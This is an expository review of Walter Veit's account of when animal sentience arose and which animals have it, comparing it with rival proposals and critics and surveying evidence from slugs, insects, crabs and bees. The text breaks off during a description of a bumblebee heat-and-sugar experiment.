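# Walter Veit on when animal sentience began and which animals have it

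## Earlier proposals about when animals began to feel, up to 2021

Animal sentience is the capacity of animals to feel. Fossils preserve shells, claws and the outlines of eyes, but not feelings, so biologists and philosophers have to work backwards from living animals to estimate when sentience began. Their estimates differ by more than three billion years.

Walter Veit is a philosopher at the University of Reading. Routledge published a book based on his 2022 doctoral thesis at Sydney, *Health, Agency, and the Evolution of Consciousness*, in 2023 as *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness*. In the book's second chapter, *The Explanandum*, he describes his subject as the evolutionary origins of consciousness and its distribution across the tree of life, or when sentience arose and which living animals have it.

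### What the words mean

People use "sentience" in at least three ways. Some mean any subjective experience, others mean only the simplest kind, which evolved first, and others mean the capacity for pleasure and pain. In his 2022 article *Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness*, Veit deliberately combines the three meanings. He takes sentience to be the most minimal kind of consciousness, which he thinks is feeling good or bad.

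Valence is the positive or negative quality of an experience. It is negative in pain, hunger and fear, and positive in pleasure. Evaluative experience is experience with valence, as distinct from sensory experience such as seeing a shape or smelling smoke.

Not everyone uses "sentience" as Veit does. In *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience* (2021), Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at Sydney who advised Veit on his thesis, sets aside the link with pleasure and pain and calls an organism sentient if it can have felt experience of some kind. Other authors write only about the sensory side of experience. People who give different dates for the origin of sentience may therefore be dating different things.

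### Dates and family tree

Veit uses a date of about 800 million years ago for the split between the animal branch and the rest of life. In *Animal Evolution and Subjective Experience*, Godfrey-Smith (2017) gives a range of 700 to 900 million years ago and warns that researchers dispute all such dates, though they agree more on the order of the branchings. The first definite animal fossils come from the Ediacaran period, about 635 to 541 million years ago. Many of those animals lived fixed in place or drifted, and a few probably crawled about, grazing on mats of microbes. In the Cambrian explosion that followed, animals with legs, claws and sophisticated eyes appeared over roughly 20 million years, along with most of today's basic body plans. Molecular estimates date the first insects to about 479 million years ago, after the Cambrian had ended.

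Sponges, which have no nervous system, branched off early in the animal family tree. A later split separated the cnidarians (jellyfish, corals and anemones) from the bilaterians, animals with a left and a right side. The bilaterians then split into two groups. One includes vertebrates and starfish. The other includes arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans), molluscs (snails, clams, octopuses) and nematodes (roundworms), which are more closely related to arthropods than to molluscs.

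Godfrey-Smith insists that animal evolution forms a tree and not a ladder, so no living animal is "lower" than another. He adds that the last common ancestor of arthropods, vertebrates and octopuses lived in the Ediacaran and was probably a simple, worm-like creature. If a bee, a human and an octopus all feel, then either that worm already had some feeling or feeling evolved more than once.

### From early reptiles to the first cells

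In the opening pages of his thesis, Veit collects published views on which things are sentient, ranging from no organism at all to everything in the universe. Six proposals matter most for his work. Nearly all of them rely on a marker, an observable feature that researchers take as a sign of sentience.

The most recent date comes from the physiologist Michel Cabanac. In *The Emergence of Consciousness in Phylogeny*, Cabanac, Cabanac and Parent (2009) compared amniotes (reptiles, birds and mammals) with amphibians and earlier vertebrates. They found that the two groups differ in dopamine production and sleep structure, and that only amniotes play, acquire taste aversions, respond to emotion with a racing heart and a raised temperature, and let sensory pleasure guide their decisions. They concluded that consciousness emerged among the early amniotes, lizard-like animals that first appeared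 about 350 to 330 million years ago. Its function, they proposed, is to optimise behaviour through a common mental pathway of pleasure and displeasure. A lizard that must choose between a warm rock and a meal in the cold has no physical unit for comparing heat with food, but it can compare how good each one feels. Pleasure and displeasure thus serve as a common currency, a single scale for comparing the values of different actions.

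The date depends on what fish and amphibians lack, and it is hard to show that an animal lacks something. Following a 2013 review of invertebrate learning, for example, Godfrey-Smith told a conference that wasps had not shown instrumental learning, which is learning from the good and bad consequences of one's own actions. He then found a study reporting it in a parasitic wasp and removed wasps from his list before he put the talk online.

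The psychologist Arthur Reber is at the opposite extreme. *Caterpillars, consciousness and the origins of mind* (Reber 2016) introduced his Cellular Basis of Consciousness model, which assumes that sentience is an inherent feature of life. The marker of sentience is therefore being alive, which puts its origin more than three billion years ago and includes every living thing. Even bacteria have minds on this view, though Reber concedes that these are very tiny and "don't do much". Reber can cite a sizeable literature on sensing and decision-making in single cells. Few biologists would dispute that literature, but it describes behaviour, and Reber relies on his starting assumption to infer feeling from it.

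### The Cambrian proposals

Most of the detailed proposals fall between these two. In *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period* (2013), the neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt used the brain's sensory maps to date consciousness to the Cambrian. In many brains, signals from the eye or the skin keep their spatial layout as they travel inwards, so the brain holds a map of what the animal senses. Feinberg and Mallatt proposed that when such maps pass through several levels of processing and combine across the senses, the animal experiences them as mental images. All living vertebrates have these maps, even the lamprey, a jawless fish, so the capacity should go back to the first vertebrates, more than 520 million years ago.

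By the time of *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* (2020), Feinberg and Mallatt had a second criterion, complex operant learning, for feelings with valence. An animal capable of it remembers from experience what to avoid and what to approach. Only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) met both criteria. Since these three lines evolved their complex brains independently, Feinberg and Mallatt inferred that consciousness arose three times. Their *Subjectivity "Demystified"* (2019) lists worms, jellyfish, clams and sea stars among the animals left out.

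Feinberg and Mallatt do give an argument for leaving out the worms. A foraging roundworm can follow a stimulus, but once it loses the trail it searches without a target, whereas an animal with a mapped image of its surroundings can navigate. The animals behave differently, but it is less clear that they differ in feeling, because a worm might hurt without having any picture of where it is. Feinberg and Mallatt themselves describe their two criteria as assumptions.

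Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who combine neuroscience with evolutionary biology, chose unlimited associative learning as their marker of minimal consciousness. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* (Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2016) presented the idea, and the book *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019) developed it at length. Many animals can learn that one simple stimulus, such as a touch, predicts something bad. An animal capable of unlimited associative learning can also combine several features, such as a colour and a sound, into one new compound, attach a positive or negative value to it, and use the result as a basis for more learning. The number of things it could learn this way has no practical limit.

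Browning and Veit (2021), in *Evolutionary biology meets consciousness*, reviewed the book and set out how the argument works. Ginsburg and Jablonka first list seven attributes that, in their reading of the science, are together enough for consciousness:

- information that many mental processes can use
- the binding of perceptions into one experience
- selection and attention
- states that are about the body or the world
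- experiences that last through time
- values and emotions
- a distinction between self and surroundings

They then argue that unlimited associative learning requires all seven, so an animal that learns in this way must have the machinery for consciousness. They place its origin in the Cambrian, when predators and prey drove each other to evolve better learning, and think it probably evolved two or three separate times. Veit's thesis lists them among those who count all vertebrates and some invertebrates, such as cephalopods, crustaceans and insects, as sentient.

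Veit and Heather Browning, a philosopher who often writes with him, found much of this convincing. They thought it "highly likely" that animals with this kind of learning are minimally conscious. But an animal that fails the test may still feel, and some simpler form of learning might be enough. Researchers also can't check whether the learning requires consciousness without first knowing, by some other means, which animals are conscious.

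Browning and Veit raised a further difficulty that affects the date. Selection for open-ended learning may have built the neural systems that gave rise to consciousness, or those systems may have already existed for some other reason and made the learning possible. The book sometimes favors the first account and sometimes the second. If the second is right, consciousness had begun by the time the first open-ended learners appeared, but it could be older than they are.

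Ginsburg and Jablonka's change of mind shows how the choice of marker affects both the date given for the origin of consciousness and the list of animals counted as conscious. Feinberg and Mallatt report that Ginsburg and Jablonka's earlier papers linked consciousness to associative learning in general and placed its origin in the Ediacaran, with the first worm-like bilaterians. Worms and sea slugs can learn by association, so they qualify under that marker. When the marker becomes open-ended learning, simple associative learning is no longer enough, and the date moves forward to the Cambrian without any new fossil evidence. The date is the estimated age of the earliest ancestors that had the marker, and the list consists of their descendants that still have it.

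In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Andrew Barron and Colin Klein date subjective experience to the Cambrian by comparing vertebrate and insect brains. They argue that the vertebrate midbrain simulates the moving animal's state and position, and that this unified, animal-centred representation is sufficient for subjective experience. Very different structures do a comparable job in insect brains, so Barron and Klein conclude that insects have subjective experience too. In their account, the system evolved in both groups to help animals find their way and distinguish changes in the world from sensory changes caused by their own movement. They infer the Cambrian date from the presence of these structures at the base of each group. The first insects appeared after the Cambrian, so the date requires them to have inherited the system from older arthropods.

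This argument depends on the midbrain, but most researchers look for the basis of consciousness in the cerebral cortex. Anyone who thinks a cortex is necessary will not accept the comparison with insects. In a commentary on Barron and Klein, Søvik and Perry (2016) used a more general requirement, a centralised nervous system that integrates sensing with movement. Only bilaterians have one, so by this requirement jellyfish and sponges cannot be sentient, and the ancestor of all bilaterians probably was not sentient either.

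*Gut consciousness*, an October 2026 paper, notes that the leading accounts still converge on the Cambrian although their criteria differ substantially. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Image-forming eyes, navigation and open-ended learning all belong to fast, mobile animals with sizeable brains, which first appear in Cambrian rocks, so almost any marker of that sort would give the same date.

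### Godfrey-Smith's gradual account

Godfrey-Smith also gives the Cambrian a large role, but he doesn't rely on any single marker. His account begins with what biologists call minimal cognition, which is sensing conditions that matter to the organism and responding to them. All known cells do this. Reber would already call it sentience, but Godfrey-Smith says only that it provides some ingredients of subjectivity, such as a thin point of view.

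Animals then had to evolve these abilities again at the scale of a many-celled body. The first nervous systems, probably in creatures roughly like cnidarians, mainly coordinated movement. The living polyp *Hydra* has four separate nerve nets with different tasks and little integration among them. Bilaterians were more integrated, and during the Cambrian animals evolved vision, predation and much tighter feedback between acting and sensing. Even the nematode *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, has circuitry that compensates for the sensory effects of its own movements. An animal organised this way tracks the difference between itself and everything else, and Godfrey-Smith thinks its neural activity becomes more like experience as these features accumulate.

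Godfrey-Smith describes much of this story as an account of how things could possibly have gone, and it doesn't give a definite list of animals that feel. In his 2017 talk, he thought it probably feels like something to be an octopus, a bee or a crab. Beyond those he was "more wary" and spoke of animals with something that approximates experience.

| Proposal | Marker | Date | Animals included |
|---|---|---|---|
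| Cabanac and colleagues | Pleasure in decisions, with play, taste aversion and emotional fever | Early amniotes, about 350–330 million years ago | Reptiles, birds, mammals |
| Feinberg and Mallatt | Mapped senses that converge in the brain; complex operant learning | Cambrian, about 540–500 million years ago | Vertebrates, arthropods, cephalopods |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka, reviewed by Browning and Veit | Unlimited associative learning | Cambrian | Vertebrates and some invertebrates, including cephalopods, crustaceans and insects |
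| Barron and Klein | A unified model of the moving animal in its surroundings | Cambrian | Vertebrates and at least the insects |
| Godfrey-Smith | No single marker; agency and subjectivity grow by degrees | Gradual, with a major step in the Cambrian | Many animals clearly or probably, others only in part |
| Reber | Being alive | Origin of life, more than three billion years ago | All organisms |

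### What Veit took from Cabanac and Godfrey-Smith

Veit says that he owes much to Cabanac, from whom he takes the idea of a common currency. Behavioural ecologists had long used that phrase for a modelling device that puts the costs and benefits of different actions on one scale. Cabanac used it for the pleasure or displeasure that an animal feels and that determines what it does next. Veit keeps this idea but rejects Cabanac's date for its origin, because he thinks the capacity is much older than the amniotes.

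Veit took the form of his explanation from Godfrey-Smith, who proposed in 1996 that the function of cognition is to help an agent deal with a complex environment. That proposal left out subjective experience. Veit's thesis is that the function of consciousness is to help an organism deal with the trade-offs it faces over its life in surviving and reproducing. Veit also shares Godfrey-Smith's gradualism and his doubt that all the features on a list like Ginsburg and Jablonka's had to appear together.

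Godfrey-Smith argued in 2021 that experience has no function of its own, because anything that acts as animals do already acts from a point of view, which leaves nothing further for experience to do. Veit's whole proposal, by contrast, is that experience does have such a function.

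## Veit's hypothesis of a Cambrian origin, 2022 and 2023

In *Consciousness, complexity, and evolution*, Veit (2022) introduced the term "pathological complexity" in a short commentary on integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a biologically neutral kind of complexity. He agreed that consciousness is related to complexity, but wanted a kind of complexity that matters to a living thing. His full argument followed later that year in "Complexity and the Evolution of Consciousness", where he states the pathological complexity thesis: "The function of consciousness is to enable the agent to ..."

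Veit uses "pathological complexity" to mean the complexity of the trade-offs an organism faces in surviving and reproducing. The term does not refer to disease, and he accepts "life history complexity" as an equally good and perhaps less confusing name. Every organism faces such trade-offs, including bacteria, which he does not consider sentient. But he argues that in the Cambrian, this complexity grew so fast for animals that feeling became worth having.

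### From muscles to feelings

Veit's argument starts with a proposal by Fred Keijzer and colleagues that the first nervous systems evolved to coordinate muscle contractions, not to process information from the senses. An animal with millions of cells needs this coordination to move around. In his 1996 account of cognition, Godfrey-Smith had instead stressed the complexity of the outside world. Veit thinks each account neglects half of the problem, because an animal's difficulties depend on its body and its surroundings together. In a very changeable environment, for example, an organism may do best by becoming simpler and breeding fast when conditions are good.

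Once a body moves as a unit, doing one thing rules out doing another. Veit (2024), in *The role of consciousness in adaptive behaviour*, points out that plants do most things in parallel, but an animal cannot sleep and forage at the same time. It has to weigh the benefit of each action against what it gives up, and the answer depends on its own condition and its surroundings. Veit sees the origin of choice in this need to weigh actions, and he treats the simple grasping of soft corals as a borderline case.

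The problem is harder for animals whose bodies can move in more ways. Veit first described an animal's "degrees of freedom" roughly as the number of alternative actions open to it. David Spurrett, a philosopher whose work on the evolution of preferences had influenced Veit, objected that the term correctly refers to the independent ways a body can vary, and that these can increase without adding new behaviour. Veit accepted the correction in a 2023 reply to his critics. An animal has to choose an action and also work out how to perform it, which is a separate problem.

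The choices multiply quickly, as an example that is not Veit's illustrates. If an animal's condition consists of two bodily variables, energy and temperature, each with 10 levels, it can be in 100 states. With three possible actions (feed, rest, crawl away), there are 300 state-action pairs to evaluate. Adding water, injury, fatigue and readiness to breed, also with 10 levels each, raises the number of states to a million. With 12 possible actions, there are then 12 million pairs, 40,000 times as many as before. Biologists who model animal behaviour face the same difficulty, and Veit cites Marc Mangel and Colin Clark's 1986 warning that such calculations become infeasible as variables are added.

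A common currency makes the choice simpler. In the same illustration, each level of each variable could raise or lower the value of each action by a fixed amount, and the animal would choose the action with the highest total. That takes only 6 × 10 × 12 = 720 numbers. The method is rough because it ignores how hunger and injury might interact. It also works only if hunger, cold and injury are all measured in the same unit, so that their effects can be added.

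Veit then proposes that sentient animals feel these values. Natural selection could not give animals direct knowledge of how each action would affect their reproduction. It gave them feelings as a stand-in, so that what usually helps reproduction feels good and what usually harms it feels bad. Competing impulses meet at a bottleneck in the nervous system, and the animal does what feels best, or least bad. Veit calls the first such animals "Benthamite creatures", after Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who held that pleasure and pain govern what people do.

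Veit describes their experience as a momentary, general feeling of their own state, without any felt image of their surroundings. In his account, thirst, hunger and richer sensory experience came later and built on this basic feeling. In 2024 he described sensory experience as a gradual enrichment of that feeling, and self-awareness as a further improvement in distinguishing signals inside the body from signals outside it. He thinks both probably followed quickly, within the Cambrian.

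### Whether the currency needs to be felt

Spurrett objected in his commentary that the 720 numbers in the illustration would serve their purpose whether or not the animal felt anything. An unconscious system could learn from rewards, or rank the available actions well enough to track fitness, and so make the same choices. He also asked how much feeling contributes even if Veit is right, since an unconscious process has to turn all the information about the body and the world into a simple feeling, which is only what Spurrett called an "executive summary".

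Veit conceded most of this, agreeing that the unconscious work may be the more impressive achievement and that evolution could have solved the problem without sentience. He now claimed only that feeling was an efficient solution, "perhaps the best one for the circumstances", and probably easier for early animals to evolve than a ranking built from representations.

His first main reason was that an animal choosing between sleeping and drinking needs to know how much better one is than the other, which a ranking alone doesn't show. His second was that engineers had failed to build robots that could handle the choices of even simple animals. Neither reason shows that the currency has to be felt. An unconscious system can use amounts as easily as ranks, as with the 720 numbers, and the difficulty of building such robots doesn't show what enables animals to make these choices.

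The philosopher Jeremy Pober makes the objection more specific in *Non-Experiential Evaluation*, naming two systems that could have supplied a common currency before feeling did. One is unconscious affect, a positive or negative reaction that influences behaviour without the person noticing it. In experiments that Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger published in 2000, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them and reported no change in how they felt. Thirsty participants nevertheless poured themselves more of a fruit drink after happy faces and less after angry ones. In a second experiment, participants who took a sip rated the drink higher, and put a higher price on it, after happy faces. Pober argues that a reaction with the same effects as feeling but lower demands would have evolved first.

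The other system is reward learning, which compares the reward an animal expected with the one it got and adjusts the stored value. Pober thinks this, or a simpler system that only stored values, came even earlier. A feeling exists only while the animal has it, so it can't store what worked in the past.

The experiments are weaker evidence about Cambrian animals than about people because the participants were humans with ordinary conscious feelings. They may also have missed a slight change in mood. Pober has not compared the efficiency of unconscious affect with that of feeling, but Veit needs that comparison too, because his fallback is a claim about efficiency. Without it, his argument supports the evolution of a common currency much better than the evolution of a felt one.

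In *On the Evolution, Science and Metaphysics of Consciousness*, a 2025 reply to another group of critics, Veit left his answer to Pober for a separate article. He wrote in the reply that to feel bad is to be in a certain state of control that integrates the body and directs its behaviour. In his view, the feeling is what that state is like from the inside, so it is not an extra ingredient that needs a function of its own.

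This helps only if Veit can say which control states are felt. He accepts that much of the nervous system's evaluation is unconscious, and in 2024 he acknowledged that separating the conscious part from the rest remains difficult. He says that starting from evaluation narrows the gap between brain processes and experience but doesn't close it.

### Whether consciousness is an adaptation at all

If unconscious processes could do the same job, natural selection may never have favoured feeling for its own sake. In *Toward a solid philosophical foundation of animal consciousness research*, Suzuki (2025) doubts that it makes sense to call a ground plan adaptive in the way that a bat's body shape or diet is. He draws a comparison with the forelimb of four-limbed vertebrates. Bats, whales and horses share its basic arrangement of bones, and selection has fitted each version to a way of life. Specific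 kinds of experience may likewise suit specific animals, while the basic vertebrate form of consciousness is not an adaptation to anything in particular. Veit reads Suzuki as treating consciousness more as a by-product of brains that make predictions.

Veit has good answers to the point about ground plans. He replies that selection still acts on them. Snakes, caecilians (limbless amphibians) and legless lizards have all lost the forelimb, and he expects that consciousness could also disappear from a lineage where it stopped being useful. He adds that an adaptation can have several functions, as skeletons and immune systems do.

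His other two arguments are weaker against the by-product view. He argues that the neural machinery of consciousness uses a lot of resources, so selection would have removed it if it brought no benefit. But if experience is a by-product of machinery whose better predictions outweigh the resources it uses, selection would keep both. He also points out that Suzuki himself thinks consciousness evolved separately in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, which Veit finds much less plausible if it had no benefits. But a by-product would also evolve repeatedly wherever similar machinery did.

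### Whether feeling can stand alone

Veit's longest-running dispute is with Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg, whose marker of sentience is unlimited associative learning. In *Sentience as a System Property* (2023), they hold that sentience belongs to a whole system, in which the senses, movement, memory and values evolved together as open-ended learning developed. Veit thinks one part, the evaluative system, is enough. A bare feeling of good or bad could help an animal avoid harm before the other capacities had evolved.

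He also objects that their list of attributes comes from theories of human consciousness. According to Veit, they answered that they had surveyed studies of both humans and animals for over a decade, and had left out language and other sophisticated abilities. Veit still considers the list human-centred, because so much research on animal consciousness relies on tests developed for people. Their concession that an animal without open-ended learning may still be sentient gives him a stronger argument, but it is not evidence that any such animal existed.

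Suzuki asked what an animal with only evaluative experience would be evaluating. He wrote that an animal in a "hedonic dream" could not act effectively in the real world. Veit answers that the animal's senses could work unconsciously, and that the feeling would only have to prompt the animal to stop or continue what it was doing.

That picture is coherent, but a signal to stop or carry on evaluates only the current action. The animal in the illustration has eleven other actions, and it needs a value for each to compare them. If it learns those values, it also needs memory, which is part of the system that Jablonka and Ginsburg describe. Veit could say that the memory was also unconscious, but then unconscious processes would do most of the comparing, and Spurrett's question about what feeling adds would arise again.

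### The fossil story

Veit uses two bursts of animal evolution to date the origin of feeling. In 2003 Ben Waggoner sorted fossils dating from about 575 million years ago to the start of the Cambrian into three assemblages, groups of species that fossilised at around the same time. From oldest to youngest, they are the Avalon, the White Sea and the Nama. In 2008 Bing Shen and colleagues found that the range of body forms had already expanded rapidly in the Avalon. They called this the Avalon explosion and asked what had kept the range from growing further in the two later assemblages.

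The White Sea fossils include animals with bilaterian bodies and signs of crawling on the seafloor, but in the Nama the larger mobile animals mostly disappear. Veit suggests that their bodies allowed more actions than they could choose between efficiently, because they had no common currency for comparing the options. He thinks Cambrian animals had one, so they could benefit from complex bodies.

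Jablonka and Ginsburg objected that Ediacaran animals had lasted 33 million years, which is hard to reconcile with an inability to manage their own bodies. Veit replied that he had never meant the lack of a common currency to be the only cause of their extinction. Many of the animals grazed on microbial mats, he argued, and as the mats dwindled over several million years, the animals could no longer support their bodies and, without a common currency, could not evolve new designs that might have saved them.

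The reply makes the hypothesis more plausible and also much weaker. In 2022 Veit wrote that White Sea animals failed to cope with a rapid expansion of their degrees of freedom. In 2023 he welcomed Jablonka and Ginsburg's point that Ediacaran animals had poor senses, limited movement and no need for a complex system for setting priorities. But animals with few choices don't face the overload that his original explanation requires.

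Recent palaeontology creates a further problem with the timing. The biologist Ariel Chipman reviews the sequence of events in a preprint, *An increase in animal diversity was facilitated by ecologically-driven brain complexity*. Moving bilaterians first became indisputably common in the Nama, about 550 million years ago, probably after a mass extinction. Most were small and grazed on the microbial mats. At the start of the Cambrian, 538.8 million years ago, animals began burrowing into the seafloor and broke up the mats. The Nama animals that depended on the mats then died out.

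Mobile animals were therefore spreading in the Nama, the stage at which Veit says they were failing. He can reply that he meant the larger ones, and that small worms had simpler decisions to make. The decline of the mats is a harder problem for him. In Chipman's sequence, it came roughly ten million years after the White Sea animals gave way to the Nama ones, so it can't explain that earlier loss. It can help to explain the end of the Nama animals, but in that case the cause was other animals' new behaviour.

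### Cause or effect of the Cambrian explosion

Veit describes sentience as both an effect and a cause. In the 2022 article, he argues that more complex bodies created the need for a common currency, and that this currency then set off the Cambrian explosion. In 2024 he wrote that it allowed natural selection to produce body plans that it could not have reached before. The two claims are consistent if there was a feedback loop in which somewhat more capable bodies made feeling useful, and feeling then made still more capable bodies worth having. Feeling would have to appear between those two increases in capability, but fossils do not show when it appeared.

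Chipman thinks it is a mistake to look for one cause. He calls the explosion a cascade of linked events, each with several causes, that began in the Ediacaran and continued after the Cambrian. The early stages affected nearly all bilaterians. Some groups, such as the shelled brachiopods and the priapulid worms, produced many species without evolving complex organs. If a felt currency started the explosion, the ancestors of these groups presumably had it too, yet their bodies stayed simple. If it appeared only in the groups that became complex, it came too late to start the explosion.

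In Chipman's account, complex brains came later and evolved separately, first in arthropods, then in molluscs and annelids (segmented worms) during the Cambrian, and in vertebrates only in the Ordovician, the next period. He proposes that crowded ecosystems gave animals more signals to process, which favoured more complex brains, and that evolution then reused the genetic machinery for building brains to build other complex organs. Like Veit, Chipman describes a loop in which better control leads to more elaborate bodies, but Chipman's loop begins with sensing the environment rather than with choosing actions.

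Chipman's proposal is about brains rather than feelings, and biologists have not yet made the genetic comparisons that would test it. Still, his timeline makes it unlikely that one change in how animals made decisions set off the whole Cambrian explosion. Feelings that helped animals weigh their options could have contributed to the later stages, in the lineages that evolved complex brains.

### What dopamine suggests about the date

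Veit's evidence from brain chemistry does not fit easily with a Cambrian date. Almost all vertebrates share a system for reward and punishment that uses dopamine, a chemical messenger. Nematodes also use dopamine to organise their movements. Veit notes that it appears to be at least as old as the bilaterian body plan, and takes this as evidence that valence is ancient.

But bilaterians were already living in the Ediacaran. If their dopamine systems produced feelings of good and bad, then the mobile animals of the White Sea and the Nama already had the feelings whose absence Veit blames for their decline. Sentience would be older than the Cambrian, and its absence could not explain why the first burst of animal evolution failed.

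He could avoid this by saying that dopamine at first only helped to control movement. Veit comes close to this answer when he quotes Spurrett's suggestion that preferences grew out of motor systems shared with creatures that could move but not learn. That would keep the Cambrian date, but dopamine would then be evidence only for the age of some of the parts from which a felt currency later evolved. A felt currency that first appeared in the Cambrian would also have had to evolve separately in arthropods and vertebrates, because their lineages had already split.

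If ancient dopamine systems already carried feeling, nematodes probably inherited it, but if feeling came later, their own lineage would have had to evolve it. In 2023 Veit left the question open, saying that nematodes "may well turn out to be sentient".

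## Which living animals Veit takes to be sentient, 2022 to 2026

Veit has said more about when feeling began than about which living animals have it. In his 2023 reply to critics, he called it an open question which animals have a common currency and declined to give confident estimates. He discusses particular groups in that reply, in the 2022 article *Towards a Comparative Study of Animal Consciousness*, and in a 2025 article that also deals with plants.

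| Group | Veit's position | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most vertebrates, octopuses | Plausibly both feeling and sensory experience | He treats this as common ground |
| Crustaceans | Well supported, at least for crabs, lobsters and shrimps | They tend wounds and make trade-offs |
| Insects | Likely, with both kinds of experience, though some lines may have lost consciousness | Trade-offs, learning and mood-like states, mostly in bees |
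| Gastropods (slugs and snails) | Perhaps feeling, with little or no sensory experience | Fear-like learning and lasting wariness after injury |
| Nematodes | Open | Too little research on their decisions |
| Cnidarians, comb jellies | Presumably not sentient | An evaluative system alone is not enough |
| Plants | No, or only a very small probability | They have no competing actions for feeling to settle |
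| Bacteria | No | They cope with trade-offs by other means |

In *Comparative Consciousness Research in Ecological Context* (2025), Veit discusses animals from the top row (elephants, macaques and plovers) without asking whether they feel at all. He calls gastropods and insects boundary cases, and most of his arguments about living animals concern those two groups.

### Slugs that feel and bees that only see

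In 2020 Godfrey-Smith suggested that some living animals might have either feeling or sensory experience without the other. Slugs have simple senses but react to injury in rich and lasting ways, so a slug might feel bad without any experience of its surroundings. Bees and flies have sharp eyes and control complicated flight, yet they seem indifferent to severe damage. A bee might therefore see the world without anything feeling good or bad.

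The suggestion about slugs fits Veit's view, since he thinks the first sentient animals were like that, but the suggestion about bees would undermine his whole account if true. He holds that the brain's processing of colours and shapes becomes conscious only by feeding into an evaluation of what to do. If an animal had visual experience but no good or bad feelings, that evaluation could not be the core of consciousness.

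The evidence on slugs goes back to 1981, when Terry Walters and colleagues paired the smell of shrimp with an electric shock in experiments on *Aplysia*, a large sea slug. Veit recounts that the slugs later froze and stopped feeding when they smelled shrimp without a shock, and that a light touch in the presence of the smell made them withdraw and flee. Walters called this conditioned fear. Gastropods also stay more sensitive for a long time after an injury, which Walters thinks helps an animal behave cautiously until it has healed. According to Godfrey-Smith, Walters is more cautious about calling *Aplysia* sentient.

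Veit adds an argument from life history. Many slugs have no shell, and their behaviour is probably too limited for them to tend a wound, but they heal extremely well. In 2021 researchers described sea slugs that shed their whole body, including the heart, and grew a new one from the head. An animal that is easily hurt and recovers fully has good reason to stay wary while it heals. Veit says this doesn't prove slugs are conscious. He also makes an exception for some swimming, predatory gastropods, whose sharp eyes may give them visual experience as well.

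The evidence that slugs lack sensory experience is weaker. The slugs in Walters's experiment learned about a smell, but no test showed that they feared the smell without experiencing it. Veit and Godfrey-Smith infer that slugs have no sensory experience because slug senses are simple.

### Veit's answer about insects

Godfrey-Smith relied on a 1984 review by Craig Eisemann and colleagues, which described insects that kept feeding or mating while a predator ate them. He wrote that nobody had ever seen an insect tend a wound. Veit found that the review cited an experiment in which cockroaches groomed the spot where researchers had punctured their abdomens. In 2021, Godfrey-Smith conceded to Veit that he should not have included grooming among the things insects never do.

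Veit argues that indifference to injury doesn't show a general lack of feeling. Most adult insects live short lives, and they generally can't regrow a lost limb or repair their bodies. In a colony, other workers can replace an injured one. An adult insect would therefore gain little from nursing a wound, but hunger, thirst and heat still matter to it. Larvae must survive to become adults, and those of fruit flies and hawkmoths do become more sensitive after injury, although their eyes are much simpler than an adult's. Veit thinks that what an insect feels may change with its stage of life.

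He also cites evidence of moods in bees. After researchers shook them, honeybees treated ambiguous smells more pessimistically, and bumblebees behaved more optimistically after an unexpected reward.

This is a good reply to the claim that an animal that feels no pain feels nothing. It is less useful for deciding whether insects feel at all, because it could explain almost any result. If insects nursed their wounds, that would count as evidence of feeling, and if they didn't, one could say that pain isn't worth having given how they live.

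The honeybee morphine study fits his answer. In 2017 Groening and colleagues put a clip that pressed on one leg on some bees and cut off the end of a leg on others. They then offered the bees sugar solution with and without morphine. Neither injury increased the bees' relative preference for morphine, although the amputated bees drank more of both solutions. The study found no sign that injured bees seek pain relief, but it didn't test whether they feel hunger or dislike heat.

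Newer work suggests that Veit conceded too much about pain. According to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, a group including the philosopher Jonathan Birch and the bee researcher Lars Chittka applied eight criteria for sentience to insects. Flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six, which the group counted as "strong evidence for pain". *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant* reports lasting changes in the ant *Lasius niger*, which reacts to normally harmless stimuli and overreacts to harmful ones. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* adds an example unrelated to injury, in which male fruit flies deprived of mating seek out alcohol.

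The ant result supports Veit's conclusion that insects evaluate what happens to them, but it fits poorly with his explanation. On his account, replaceable individuals should have little use for lasting sensitivity to injury, and ant workers are replaceable.

### Crabs under shock and bees on hot feeders

Veit puts most weight on motivational trade-offs, in which an animal weighs one need against another. The best-known invertebrate example comes from experiments on hermit crabs that Appel and Elwood published in 2009. They gave crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. When a new shell appeared 20 seconds later, shocked crabs were more likely to move into it, particularly if their own shell was a kind that crabs value less. They were still more willing to switch a day later.

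Irvine (2020), in *Developing Valid Behavioural Indicators of Animal Pain*, notes Magee and Elwood's 2016 warning that the position of the wires may have made the shocks stronger in the less valued shells. Magee and Elwood therefore housed all the crabs in the same kind of shell and varied the smell of the water instead. Shocked crabs that could smell a predator were less likely to leave their shells. Irvine is more impressed by how crabs inspect a new shell, combining sight and touch to judge its size, shape and weight and remembering the result for up to 40 minutes.

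Other evidence about crustaceans comes from a 2008 experiment described in *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes*. Prawns groomed and rubbed an antenna after researchers applied acid or another caustic chemical to it. A local anaesthetic reduced both behaviours but not the rubbing that followed a pinch, so the result was mixed.

The bumblebee experiment matters more to Veit, because bees were the best candidates for animals that see without feeling. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) tested 41 foragers from eight colonies. Each bee could visit two feeders with 40% sugar solution and two alternatives with 10, 20, 30 or 40%, depending on the bee's group. A different colour marked each pair. All the feeders began at room temperature, and then the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C.

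When every feeder held 40% sugar solution, heating cut the hot feeders' share of feeding visits from about half to 30%. Bees tolerated the heat more when the unheated feeders held a weaker solution. Landings without feeding fell from an average of 2.45 on the first foraging trip to 1.09 on the last as the bees learned the feeders' colours. They were therefore choosing partly from memory, so a simple reflex to heat or sugar could not explain where they landed.

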